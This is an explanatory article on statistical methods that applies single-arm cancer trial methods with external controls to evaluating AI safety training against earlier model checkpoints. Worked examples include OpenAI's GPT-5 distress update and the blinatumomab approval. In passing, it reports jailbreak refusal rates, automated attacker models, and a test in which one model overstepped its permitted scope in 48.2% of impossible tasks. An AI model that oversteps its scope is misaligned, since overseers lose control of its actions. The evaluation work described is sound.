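# Earlier model versions as external controls for safety interventions, with methods from single-arm cancer trials

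## Single-arm trials, external controls and the comparison of model versions

In a single-arm clinical trial, every participant receives the treatment under study. There is no control group, so to judge the treatment's effect, researchers need outside data on how similar patients fare without it. They often use an external control, a comparison group from outside the trial, such as patients from an earlier trial or from hospital records. They then adjust statistically for differences between the two groups. The method is common in cancer research, and statisticians have worked on it since at least the 1970s.

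Developers of AI language models make a similar comparison. When a company trains a new version of a model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, it usually judges the result by running the same tests on the new version and an earlier one. The earlier version serves as the external control, and this creates some of the problems that cancer statisticians know well.

### Why many cancer trials have no control group

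The standard test of a drug is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients by chance to the new drug or the alternative. Because the assignment does not depend on age, tumour size or anything else about the patient, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. The group given the alternative is also a concurrent control, meaning that doctors follow it over the same period and under the same conditions as the group given the new drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on establishing efficacy based on single-arm trials* (2024) explains that single-arm trials lack both of these protections. They also lack blinding, because everyone involved knows what each patient is taking.

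Researchers accept these losses for practical and ethical reasons. Some cancers are so rare that a trial cannot recruit enough patients for two groups. Others have no effective treatment, and patients and doctors may be unwilling to accept random assignment once early results for a new one look promising.

Through accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want, if it is reasonably likely to predict that benefit. The manufacturer must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. The FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021, according to ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026). Most such approvals are for cancer drugs, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*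 (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* reports that 67 of the 93 cancer uses approved this way between 1992 and 2017 rested on single-arm trials.

The usual surrogate in these trials is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount or disappear. *Clinical Trial Considerations to Support Accelerated Approval of Oncology Therapeutics* (2023), the FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, explains that malignant tumours do not typically shrink on their own, so a response is a sign of drug activity even without a comparison group. The FDA still calls a randomised trial the preferred approach in that draft, but single-arm trials have become a more common basis for approval. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reported on a study of 385 approvals of adult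 cancer drugs, excluding blood cancers, in which the share supported by single-arm trials rose from 12.9% in 2006–2010 to 37.2% in 2021–2025.

### Why before and after is a poor comparison

The obvious way to interpret a trial with one group is to compare patients before and after treatment, and occasionally this works. In 2006 the FDA approved a drug for Pompe disease, a progressive and often fatal disorder, partly because of a trial of 18 patients with the form that begins in infancy. Davi, Mahendraratnam and colleagues (2020), in *Informing single-arm clinical trials with external controls*, describe the benchmark, which came from the records of 61 untreated patients. The expected death rate from those records was 98%, so even a few survivors would be strong evidence that the drug worked.

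Few cancers run so predictable a course, and two things then make single-arm results hard to interpret. One is regression to the mean. Suppose a trial of a drug for cancer-related fatigue admits only patients who rate their fatigue at 8 or more out of 10 on the day of screening. Fatigue fluctuates, so some of those patients are usually at 6 and were screened on a bad day. A month later, most of them will be back near 6 whether or not the drug works. The patients who would balance them out, those usually at 8 who were screened on a good day, were excluded from the trial. The group's average therefore improves, and the improvement is mistaken for an effect of the drug.

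The other is patient selection. Doctors decide whom to invite and patients decide whether to accept, and both decisions tend to depend on how well the patient is likely to do. The entry criteria capture only part of this. Trial patients also tend to go to more experienced hospitals and get closer follow-up than patients in routine care. For any of these reasons, they may outlive the average patient with the same diagnosis. The FDA therefore regards survival and time to tumour growth as generally uninterpretable in single-arm trials.

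Even the response rate, which is fairly reliable evidence that a drug does something, is weak evidence that it does more than the existing treatment. *Feasibility of Randomized Controlled Trials for Cancer Drugs* reports that between 2010 and 2019 the FDA approved 31 uses of drugs against solid tumours on the basis of single-arm studies, with a median of 104 patients per approval. The median response rate was 39%, compared with 23% for the existing standard of care. Some of that gap is probably real benefit, but the two figures come from different patients in different studies, and we can't tell from the figures alone how much of the gap is due to differences between the patients.

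### Three steps to a better comparison

*How to improve the quality of comparisons using external control cohorts* (Lambert, Lengline and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure and illustrates it with blinatumomab, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved on a single-arm trial of 86 adults.

1. Define the estimand, an exact statement of the effect to be estimated: for which patients, against which alternative, by which measure. "Does the drug work?" is too loose to count as one.
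2. Select the external controls. They should be patients who could have entered the trial, with similar care and with outcomes that their doctors measured in the same way. Earlier trials are one source, and registries and hospital records are another.
3. Choose the method of adjustment. The choice depends on the estimand and on whether the analyst has a record for each control patient or only published averages. Many of the methods use the propensity score, the probability that a patient belongs to the treated group given his or her measured characteristics.

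The order matters because the first step determines what would count as success in the other two. Estimating the effect on the patients in the trial requires different controls, and different weights on them, from estimating the effect on everybody with the disease. Lambert and colleagues also say the analyst should stop if a step fails, for instance because no suitable controls exist or an assumption behind the method does not hold. This rule is easy to overlook but may be the most useful part of the procedure, since the software for step three will produce an estimate from almost any two groups of patients, even if they are not comparable. Lambert and colleagues do not promise that an analysis which passes every step will match a well-conducted randomised trial, and they want regulators to keep following the drug after approval.

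### Checkpoints and version comparisons

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict enormous amounts of existing text. The resulting model can continue a document fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The developer saves the weights periodically during training. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and a prior checkpoint is one from before the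 change being evaluated.

A safety intervention is a change a developer makes to a model to reduce harmful behaviour. Usually the developer fine-tunes the model, either by training it on harmful requests paired with the responses it should give or by rewarding it for giving those responses. The training examples can include attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to resist malicious instructions generated by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Safety work can also involve several steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on safety testing released with the model, attributes the model's better behaviour to changes ranging from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

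To find out whether all this helped, the developer runs an evaluation suite, which consists of test items, the software and settings for running them, and a human or machine judge that decides which responses count as failures. The developer then compares the results with those of an earlier version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on one set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, here with cyberattacks), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Another test measures whether a model oversteps its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fast Company Middle East.

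These differences are large, and the safety training probably contributed to them. But they are before-and-after comparisons, and the choice of test prompts can bias them much as patient selection can bias a single-arm trial. OpenAI built one of its main sets of test conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. For a set of jailbreaks, it had attacker models write prompts specifically to defeat past GPT models, and OpenAI says that lower scores for the older models are to be expected.

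Suppose the old version fails each of 1,000 prompts one time in ten, at random. If it runs once on all of them and only the failures are kept, about 100 prompts remain. On a second run, the same version will fail about 10 of those, an apparent improvement of 90 percentage points with no training. Running both versions afresh on the finished set removes this effect, but the set consists of the old version's particular weak spots. A new version that was no safer overall but had different weak spots would still score better.

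### What carries over from patients to models

The correspondence between the two fields is fairly close.

| | Single-arm cancer trial | Comparison of model versions |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | New drug | Safety intervention |
| Treated group | Patients in the trial | New version |
| External control | Patients from earlier trials or records | Prior checkpoint |
| Outcome | Tumour response, survival | Share of responses that the judge counts as failures |
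| Both conditions on the same unit | Not possible | Often possible, if the unit is a prompt |

The last row is an advantage for AI developers. A patient who has taken the new drug cannot relive the same months without it, but a developer that has kept an old checkpoint can run it on the same prompts as the new version. Model weights also don't change on their own, as a disease can, so there is no spontaneous recovery to allow for. Sometimes testers can even keep the model the same and change only its safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside team tested a single checkpoint with different safeguards switched on and off, which is about as close as anyone can get to observing one patient with and without the drug at the same time.

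Not every published comparison makes use of this. OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those it launched, and warns against comparing them with scores in older system cards. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* contains a similar warning because Google had changed its tests.

The unit of analysis is harder to choose for models than for patients. In a trial the unit is the patient, but with models it may be the prompt, the conversation, the user or the model itself, and the choice can change the result a great deal. OpenAI's tests for Astra use different units. Some count conversations, some count single attacks, and one counts the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attempts. Suppose a model fails on 1% of attempts, each independent of the others. It is 99% safe per attempt, but if each attacker makes 100 attempts, it withstands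 only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of attackers.

Another difficulty is that the sample size depends on the question. If we want to know whether a new version fails less often than an old one on a certain kind of prompt, the prompts are the units, and 10,000 of them make a large sample. But when the question is whether the method of safety training works, and would work again on the next model, the units are models, and the sample is one that had the training and one that did not. Running more prompts doesn't enlarge that sample, just as running more blood tests on two patients doesn't add patients to a trial.

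### Confounding and exchangeability

A confounder is a factor that affects the outcome and also differs between the groups for reasons other than the treatment. Lambert and colleagues give an example in which 1 in 4 of the trial patients are severe cases, against 3 in 4 of the external controls. If, to use invented rates, 20% of severe cases and 60% of the rest respond with or without the drug, the response rate is 50% in the trial and 30% among the controls. The drug seems to add 20 percentage points, but the whole difference comes from the mix of patients. Comparing trial patients with controls of the same severity removes the difference.

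That repair depends on exchangeability, the condition that, after adjustment for the measured differences, the comparison group would have had the same outcomes as the treated group if both had received the same treatment. The analyst can adjust for severity because it is in the records. But if the trial patients were also fitter in some way that no one recorded, outcomes would still differ between patients of equal severity. Zhu, Izem and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Controlled Trials*, call this remaining difference outcome drift, and note that no one can tell from the data whether all the factors that matter were measured. The analyst has to argue that they were, using knowledge of the disease.

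Suppose the old version of a model fails on 30% of a set of jailbreaks and the new version on 10%, with the same prompts, settings and judge for both. The new version had extra safety training, but it also had a larger pretraining run, which made it better at recognizing disguised requests. Suppose that without the extra safety training it would have failed on 18%. The larger pretraining run then accounts for 12 points of the 20-point drop and the safety training for 8. Exchangeability does not hold here, because it would require the new version without its extra safety training to fail as often as the old one.

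Both versions answered the same prompts, so there is no difference in prompt mix to correct. The confounder is in the model, and methods that balance severe and mild patients can't adjust for it. Developers could find the 18% directly by training the new version both with and without the safety step, but that costs more than rerunning an old checkpoint. They usually have only the old checkpoint, so the question is whether an adjusted comparison with it can show that a safety intervention worked.

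## Stating exactly which effect is to be estimated

Whether a comparison can show that a safety intervention worked depends on what "worked" means. In the example above, the new version's failure rate was 20 percentage points lower than the old version's, and the safety training accounted for 8 of those points. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. A developer that says only that its new model is "safer than the previous version" hasn't told readers which effect it means.

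Drug regulators have had similar trouble with vague claims. Their standard format for avoiding it comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators in many countries. ICH set out the format in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), better known as E9(R1). The addendum distinguishes the estimand (the effect to be estimated) from the estimator (the method of analysis) and the estimate (the number the method produces). It also warns against letting the method determine the question.

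### The five attributes

Most accounts of the guideline give an estimand five attributes:

- the population, meaning the patients the question is about
- the treatment and the alternative to it
- the endpoint, which is what researchers measure in each patient
- the intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and change what the measurement means or make it impossible (a switch to another drug, for instance), with a rule for handling them
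- the summary measure, which turns the individual outcomes into one comparison, such as a difference in response rates.

In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) count only four attributes of an estimand, because they read the guideline as dealing with intercurrent events separately. The estimand has to cover these events whether or not they are counted as an attribute.

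In *Applying the estimand and target trial frameworks to external control analyses*, Polito, Liang and colleagues (2024) asked whether patients with metastatic lung cancer live as long on their first chemotherapy in routine care as they do in a trial. They compared 849 patients from the control groups of three randomised trials with 3,340 patients from US clinic records. Both groups received much the same drugs, so the comparison tested the outside data rather than a new treatment. At first, they disregarded any therapy that followed the first chemotherapy. But more than half of each group went on to another cancer drug, and earlier data suggested that these later drugs varied more in routine care. They therefore changed the question to how long patients would have lived without any later therapy.

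The table shows their estimand next to one a developer might write for a safety fine-tune. The system prompt in the second column is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

| Attribute | Lung cancer comparison | Safety fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with metastatic non-small-cell lung cancer who meet the trials' shared entry criteria | Requests for help with cyberattacks that users sent in a given month |
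| Treatment | First chemotherapy in a trial, against similar chemotherapy in routine care | A checkpoint with the safety fine-tune, against the same checkpoint without it, both with the same system prompt and no filters |
| Endpoint | Time to death from any cause | Whether the judge finds forbidden help in the response |
| Intercurrent events | Any later cancer drug; estimate survival as if nobody had received one | Refusals count as safe; testers repeat any run that a software crash cuts short |
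| Summary measure | Hazard ratio (one group's death rate at a given time divided by the other's) | Difference in the percentage of requests that end in failure |

Changing any entry in the last column can change the result. For example, the same fine-tune would probably look much more effective if the population were jailbreaks written to defeat the old version.

### Effects in everyone, in the treated and in the controls

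When the controls come from outside the trial, the two groups contain different mixes of patients, and the five attributes don't specify which mix to average over. *External comparators and estimands* (Rippin, 2024) argues that the ICH framework has no proper place for this choice and suggests giving it its own attribute. The three main options are the average treatment effect (ATE), which is the effect in both groups combined; the average treatment effect in the treated (ATT), which is the effect in patients like those in the trial; and the average treatment effect in the controls (ATC), which is the effect in patients like the external controls.

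Lambert and colleagues frame these as questions about blinatumomab versus stem-cell transplant. For the ATT, the question is how the patients who took blinatumomab would have done if they had all had transplants instead. For the ATC, it is how the transplant patients would have done on blinatumomab. The ATE compares how all the patients would have done on blinatumomab with how they would all have done with transplants. Lambert and colleagues warn that giving every patient either treatment may be impossible. For example, some patients might be too frail for a transplant.

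Let Y(1) be the outcome a patient would have with the new drug and Y(0) the outcome the same patient would have with the alternative. Let A = 1 for patients in the trial and A = 0 for the controls. E means "the average of", and the vertical bar means "among those with".

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1]

ATC = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 0]

Nobody observes Y(0) for a trial patient or Y(1) for a control, but the ATT requires an estimate of only the trial patients' Y(0). Zhu and colleagues explain that the ATT is the usual choice for a single-arm trial with external controls because the trial's entry criteria define the population of interest.

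The three can differ a lot. Suppose again that 1 in 4 trial patients and 3 in 4 controls are severe cases, but this time the drug works, and it raises the response rate by 10 percentage points in severe cases and 30 in the rest. The ATT is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30 = 25 points, and the ATC is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15. If the groups are the same size, the ATE is 20. Each is the correct average effect for a different group of patients, so each requires its own set of weights on the patients.

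For a model update, let the units be the prompts that users send. The treated group is the prompts sent to the new version after release, and the controls are the prompts sent to the old version before it. The ATT is the update's effect on current traffic, which matters to someone asking what the update has done for current users. The ATC is the effect the new version would have had on the old version's traffic. A developer deciding whether to release an update will usually want the ATC, since the old traffic is all it has at that point. The ATE pools the two periods, so its value depends on how many prompts came from each, and it's hard to think of a decision that would require it.

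If both versions answer one fixed set of test prompts, all three effects are equal, because the two groups contain the same prompts. Testers can also observe both Y(1) and Y(0). *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar advantage in a study where a GPT model played survey respondents, with and without information about the economy. The effect on respondent *i* is τᵢ = g(1; xᵢ) − g(0; xᵢ), where g is the model's output and xᵢ describes the respondent.

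This works well for single replies, though testers may need several runs because outputs vary. It works less well for conversations, because a user's second message is partly a reaction to the model's first reply. A developer that replays old conversations to a new version is therefore testing it on what people said to a different model.

### What "the previous version" leaves out

Lambert and colleagues list consistency among the assumptions of these methods. It requires, among other things, well-defined treatments with no "hidden" versions. "Compared with the previous version" hides at least three:

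- the safety step alone, which means the new version with its safety training against the same version without it
- the whole release, which means the new weights against the old, with every change in pretraining and fine-tuning included
- the release with its filters and system prompt, against the product that users had before.

Suppose the new product in the jailbreak example also has a filter that cuts its failure rate from 10% to 5%, and the old product had none. The safety step then lowers the failure rate by 8 points, the new release by 20 and the new product by 25. A researcher deciding whether to reuse the training method needs the effect of the safety step, which is also the hardest to estimate. A company that builds its own service on the weights needs the effect of the release, and a parent whose child uses the app needs the effect of the product.

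Developers can also test the effect of one part of the surrounding system. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's responses with and without "safety summaries", an added layer meant to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between the two.

Hernán and colleagues want similar detail about drugs. A label such as "semaglutide therapy" (semaglutide is a diabetes drug) is incomplete without rules for adjusting the dose and for stopping. If the strategy tells patients to stop when they have serious side effects, a patient who stops for that reason is still following it, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor is not. They criticise E9(R1) for making researchers consider events such as stopping treatment before they have specified the treatment strategy.

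The same applies to a filter that passes a user's request to another model. If the treatment is the product, the rerouting is part of the treatment, but if the treatment is the new weights, the rerouting is an intercurrent event.

### Counting or dropping intercurrent events

Intercurrent events are common even in randomised trials, and researchers rarely state how they handled them. The systematic review *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* found at least one such event in 95% of trials. The reviewers could work out how researchers had handled these events in only 49%, and researchers stated a strategy in just four trials.

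E9(R1) lists five strategies. Suppose some patients in a leukaemia trial go on to have a transplant, and the endpoint is survival or a measure of symptoms.

- Treatment policy: use each patient's outcome whether or not there was a transplant. The effect includes whatever the transplants did.
- Hypothetical: estimate what the outcomes would have been if nobody had had a transplant.
- Composite: make the transplant part of the endpoint, for instance by counting it as a failure of the drug.
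- While on treatment: use only what happened before the transplant.
- Principal stratum: restrict the question to patients who would not have had a transplant under either treatment.

Hernán and colleagues object to two of these. They call "while on treatment" an estimator, because it specifies which data to use without defining an effect. They also see little practical use in principal strata, since nobody can identify which patients belong to one.

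Polito and colleagues used the hypothetical strategy. They stopped counting follow-up once a patient switched to another drug, and gave more weight to similar patients who had not switched. The hazard ratio was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.13), so survival was similar in the trials and in routine care. Without the adjustment for switching it was 0.92 (0.81 to 1.05), which they describe as an estimate of a different estimand. The choice of estimand made little difference here, perhaps because 53% of patients switched in the trials and 56% in routine care. Rippin warns that intercurrent events can differ much more between a trial and outside data than between the groups of a randomised trial.

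With models, the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose an old version answers 1,000 prompts and fails on 200. The new product has a filter that passes 300 of these prompts, mostly hard ones, to a second model. The old version failed on 150 of those 300 and on 50 of the remaining 700. The new version fails on 35 of the 700 it answers, and the second model fails on 45 of its 300. With the filter off, the new version would have failed on 90 of the 300.

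| Handling of the 300 prompts | Old version | New version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the other model's answers (treatment policy) | 20% | 8% | −12 |
| Switch the filter off (hypothetical) | 20% | 12.5% | −7.5 |
| Count each transfer as a failure (composite) | 20% | 33.5% | +13.5 |
| Drop them for both versions (principal stratum) | 7.1% | 5% | −2.1 |
| Drop them for the new version only | 20% | 5% | −15 |

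The bottom row gives the largest improvement, but it is a mistake because it compares the old version on all the prompts with the new version on the easier ones. This is easy to do by accident, since a log of the new version's replies would not include the 300. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) reports a similar problem in medicine. Many analyses that claimed to include all patients regardless of later events in fact stopped following them when such an event occurred, so some may have estimated a hypothetical effect by accident.

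Each of the other rows is a legitimate answer to some question, though counting a transfer as a failure suits a test of usefulness better than a test of safety. Developers can rerun the prompts with the filter off and list the prompts that the filter does not act on. The equivalent estimates for patients rest on strong assumptions.

Refusals can even reverse a result. Suppose two versions of a model receive the same 100 dangerous requests. The old version refuses 50 and gives harmful help in 20 of its 50 answers. The new version refuses 80 and gives harmful help in 10 of its 20 answers. Harmful responses fall from 20% to 10% of all requests but rise from 40% to 50% of answered requests, because the new version has learned to refuse the obvious cases and now answers mostly disguised ones. ICH warns against comparing subsets of patients defined by what happened to them on each treatment, for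 essentially this reason.

Tool failures need a similar check. If the testing software crashes at random, testers can repeat the affected runs. Those runs are missing data, which ICH treats separately from intercurrent events. But a new version may hit more tool errors because it attempts more actions. Dropping the runs with errors would then remove those in which it was most active, and perhaps most likely to do harm.

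### The GPT-5 comparison of October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in mental or emotional distress. It later reported that the update had led to a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives this range in its introduction, then reports test scores for the new version and the 15 August version. A reader could easily assume that the range comes from those scores.

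It doesn't. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the companion post, makes clear that the 65% for mental health and the roughly 80% for emotional reliance on AI refer to live traffic. It also gives an estimated 65% for self-harm and suicide, apparently from live use as well, but credits "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. The scores on difficult test prompts are separate:

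| Topic | Pass rate on difficult tests, August to October | Fall in test failures | Reported fall in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% to 92.6% | 90% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% to 97.6% | 95% | about 80% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |

The mental health figures are especially easy to confuse because both happen to be 65. The pass rate rose by 65 percentage points on the test, and the failure rate fell by 65% in live traffic.

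Written out in full, the two mental health estimands have little in common.

| Attribute | Difficult test prompts | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Population | More than 1,000 conversations, chosen because existing models did badly on such cases | Challenging mental health conversations among ChatGPT's users |
| Treatment | October version against August version | October update against August version; OpenAI does not say whether the router and other safeguards count as part of either |
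| Endpoint | Whether a language model acting as judge passes the response | Whether the response fully complies with OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations |
| Intercurrent events | None reported | Transfers to another model, with no stated rule for counting them |
| Summary measure | Pass rate of each version | Relative fall in the rate of inadequate responses |

The test's endpoint is also unclear, because two documents describe it differently. In the addendum, a response passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. The companion post reports what appear to be the same scores as rates of compliance with desired behaviour, which sounds like a higher standard. A response could avoid all disallowed content and still be poor help for someone in a crisis.

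The post also compares the new model with a different baseline, the older model GPT-4o. Clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. These reductions are smaller than those in the headline range, but they neither confirm nor contradict it because the baseline and the judges were different.

The addendum also has a small example of the refusal problem. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI describes this as accuracy on attempted answers, but the two rates add up to 95% for August and 96% for October, which suggests that the denominator includes questions the model did not answer. Counting only attempted answers, accuracy would be about 48% and 46%. Accuracy falls by a similar amount with either denominator, but in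 the refusal example the same choice reversed the result.

For the live figure, the main difficulty is defining the treatment. By late September, OpenAI had begun testing a router that could switch individual messages in sensitive chats to a different model, according to a statement by ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley (reproduced in Willison, 2025). With the October update, OpenAI began routing these chats to GPT-5 Instant, because it now handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. Suppose the August version fails on 20% of these messages, while the October version and GPT-5 Thinking each fail on 7%. The October version then fails 65% less often than the August version, but users whose messages were already going to GPT-5 Thinking get no benefit from the update.

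The summary measure is also a problem, because a fall of 65% could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and OpenAI does not publish the failure rate in live traffic. The test scores can't supply that rate, since OpenAI says error rates on those prompts are not representative of average use. The conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the figures.

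It is also unclear whose conversations the live figure averages over. OpenAI could have run the August version on a sample of October's messages, which would estimate the ATT for single replies, or it could have compared August's conversations with October's. Its reference to improvements "observed in production traffic as we launched the new model" suggests the second method. If so, the August conversations are an external control, much like old hospital records, and the 65% depends partly on how closely those conversations resembled October's.

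## Choosing the comparison data

Old conversations, like old patients, make a fair control group only if they resemble the new ones closely enough. Stuart Pocock's *The combination of randomized and historical controls in clinical trials* (1976) lists six conditions that past patients should meet before researchers use them as controls. Lambert and colleagues still recommend a condensed version of this list.

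### Pocock's six conditions

1. The controls received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one that a control group in the new trial would get. A prior checkpoint can meet this condition if the developer has kept the exact weights and settings. A product name is not precise enough, because a developer may update a model without renaming it.

2. The controls took part in a recent study with the same entry requirements. For models, the entry requirements are the rules for getting a prompt into the test. Two versions that answer one fixed set of prompts meet the condition automatically. Two months of live traffic may not, since users and their concerns change.

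3. Researchers evaluated the outcomes in the same way. This holds if one judge scores both versions with the same software, and it often fails for scores copied from an old report.

4. Important characteristics had a similar distribution in both groups. With single prompts the distributions are identical, but long conversations can drift apart. In some of the mental health tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a simulated user reacts to each reply, so two versions that start with the same message may soon be answering different ones.

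5. The earlier study took place in the same organisation, with largely the same investigators. Hospitals differ in the care they give, and this condition limits the difference. A developer testing its own models can usually meet it, because one team controls the system prompt, the tools and the other settings. The price is that the testers work for the company that hopes to see an improvement.

6. Nothing else gives reason to expect different results. A prior checkpoint almost never meets this condition. In the jailbreak example, the larger pretraining run accounted for 12 of the 20 points.

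A careful developer can therefore meet the first five of Pocock's conditions better than most cancer researchers can and still fail the sixth, but Pocock wanted all six to be met.

### Sources of controls

Cancer researchers can take comparison data from earlier trials, registries or health records. Earlier trials usually have the most careful measurements, but another company often owns the data and may have published only averages. Registries, which record cases of a disease across a region or a network of hospitals, tend to cover more patients in less detail. Health records describe routine care and can be recent, but doctors keep them to treat patients, so they often lack information that researchers need.

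*Single-arm oncology trials and the nature of external controls arms* compared 15 cancer studies. Five took their controls from earlier trials, five from health records and five from published averages. All five studies that used health records had at least some controls from the same period as the trial, while three of the five that used earlier trials had none. However, the health records did not consistently include performance status, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life, which is one of the better predictors of survival. The studies that used published averages did not adjust for differences between patients. The 15 studies were a convenience sample, so these proportions may not be typical. None of the 15 control groups directly contributed to an FDA approval.

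In one of these studies, of a drug combination for lung cancer, the researchers drew two control groups from the same database, one from the years of the trial and one from later years. The group from the trial years resembled the trial patients more closely.

Old records rarely cover all of a trial's entry criteria. Friends of Cancer Research's *Characterizing the Use of External Controls for Augmenting Randomized Control Arms*, from a working group that included FDA and drug company staff, advises researchers to decide in advance which criteria matter most and to document what is missing.

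Developers have a similar range of sources, plus one that medicine lacks.

| Source for models | Nearest medical source | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | Published averages | Anyone can use them | No results for single prompts; settings may differ |
| Stored transcripts | Patient records from an earlier trial | The current judge can score them again | The old settings are fixed, and there may be only one reply per prompt |
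| Live logs | Health records | Real users | Traffic changes over time, and serious failures are rare |
| Fresh run of the old checkpoint | None | Same prompts, settings and judge, at the same time | Somebody must have kept the weights; old users' reactions are lost |

Running the earlier model again is the closest option to a concurrent control, and developers seem to have little reason to use older data for single-prompt tests. Outside researchers may have to, because once a company withdraws a model, they have only its published scores and any transcripts they saved.

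### The blinatumomab comparison

Amgen, the maker of blinatumomab, had no equivalent of an earlier model checkpoint that it could rerun for comparison. The drug binds to leukaemia cells and to the patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, and brings them together so that the T cells can kill the leukaemia. Amgen wanted to use it in people with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia who were in remission (leukaemia cells made up less than 5% of their bone marrow) but still had minimal residual disease. This means that they had too few leukaemia cells to see under a microscope, but more sensitive tests could detect them. Such patients have a high risk of relapse.

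The single-arm trial, called BLAST, gave the drug to 116 adults who had already had at least three blocks of intensive chemotherapy. The FDA based its approval on 86 of them. *One Single Arm Study Plus a Historic Comparator* (Taylor, 2025), an Amgen statistician's account of the case, reports that the trial's doctors were uncomfortable with assigning such patients at random. In 2009, advisers at the European Medicines Agency said they would accept a single-arm trial if good, well-matched controls were available. They also wanted an indisputable clinical effect and more than a year of follow-up.

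After one six-week cycle of treatment, 88 of 113 patients had no detectable residual disease. To find out whether they also stayed in remission longer, Amgen collected records from European leukaemia study groups on 287 patients who were diagnosed between 2000 and 2014 and received the standard care of the time. Amgen's *Background Materials for the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2018), written for the FDA's panel of outside experts, reports that 182 of these patients met criteria close to those of BLAST.

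Amgen could not use the records to compare the trial's main endpoint, the clearing of residual disease, because hospitals had not retested patients consistently. It could compare only overall survival and relapse-free survival (the time until relapse or death).

All 182 controls were in their first remission, so Amgen compared them with the 73 BLAST patients who were also in first remission and had complete data. The BLAST patients were still older at diagnosis, with an average age of 45 compared with 36 for the controls. They also had a longer average time from diagnosis to the baseline test for residual disease, at 12.8 months compared with 6.6. Amgen used propensity scores to weight the patients so that these and other measured characteristics roughly matched, and it chose the form of weighting before its analyst saw the survival results.

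After weighting, 67% of the blinatumomab group and 39% of the controls were alive without relapse at 18 months. The hazard ratio for relapse or death was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.78). For overall survival, it was 0.76 (0.47 to 1.24), so the data were compatible with a substantial benefit or none.

Lambert and colleagues list the limitations that the FDA's reviewers noted:

- The comparison covered first remissions only, though Amgen also wanted approval for later ones. Patients in second remission do worse. In BLAST their median relapse-free survival was 12.3 months, against 35.2 months in first remission. This doesn't bias the result for first remissions, but it leaves the other patients without a comparison.
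- The control study began ten years before the trial, and more than 90% of the 182 controls had their diagnosis before 2010. If leukaemia care improved in the meantime, the controls would have done worse than the BLAST patients even if the drug did nothing. Amgen's analysis assumes that care did not change.
- Different proportions of the two groups went on to have a stem-cell transplant. In BLAST as a whole it was 78%. Among the controls, transplants went with longer survival, so a difference in transplant rates could look like an effect of the drug.
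- Laboratories had measured residual disease with different techniques and at different times, some locally and some centrally. A patient near the cutoff of one leukaemia cell in 1,000 might qualify in one laboratory and not in another.
- The groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

Amgen got similar results for relapse-free survival with and without adjusting for transplants. That is mildly reassuring but not conclusive, because a drug that clears residual disease may allow more patients to have a transplant, in which case the benefit of the transplant is partly due to the drug. An unmeasured difference would have to be fairly strong to account for a halving of the rate of relapse or death. The overall survival result was too uncertain to need such an explanation.

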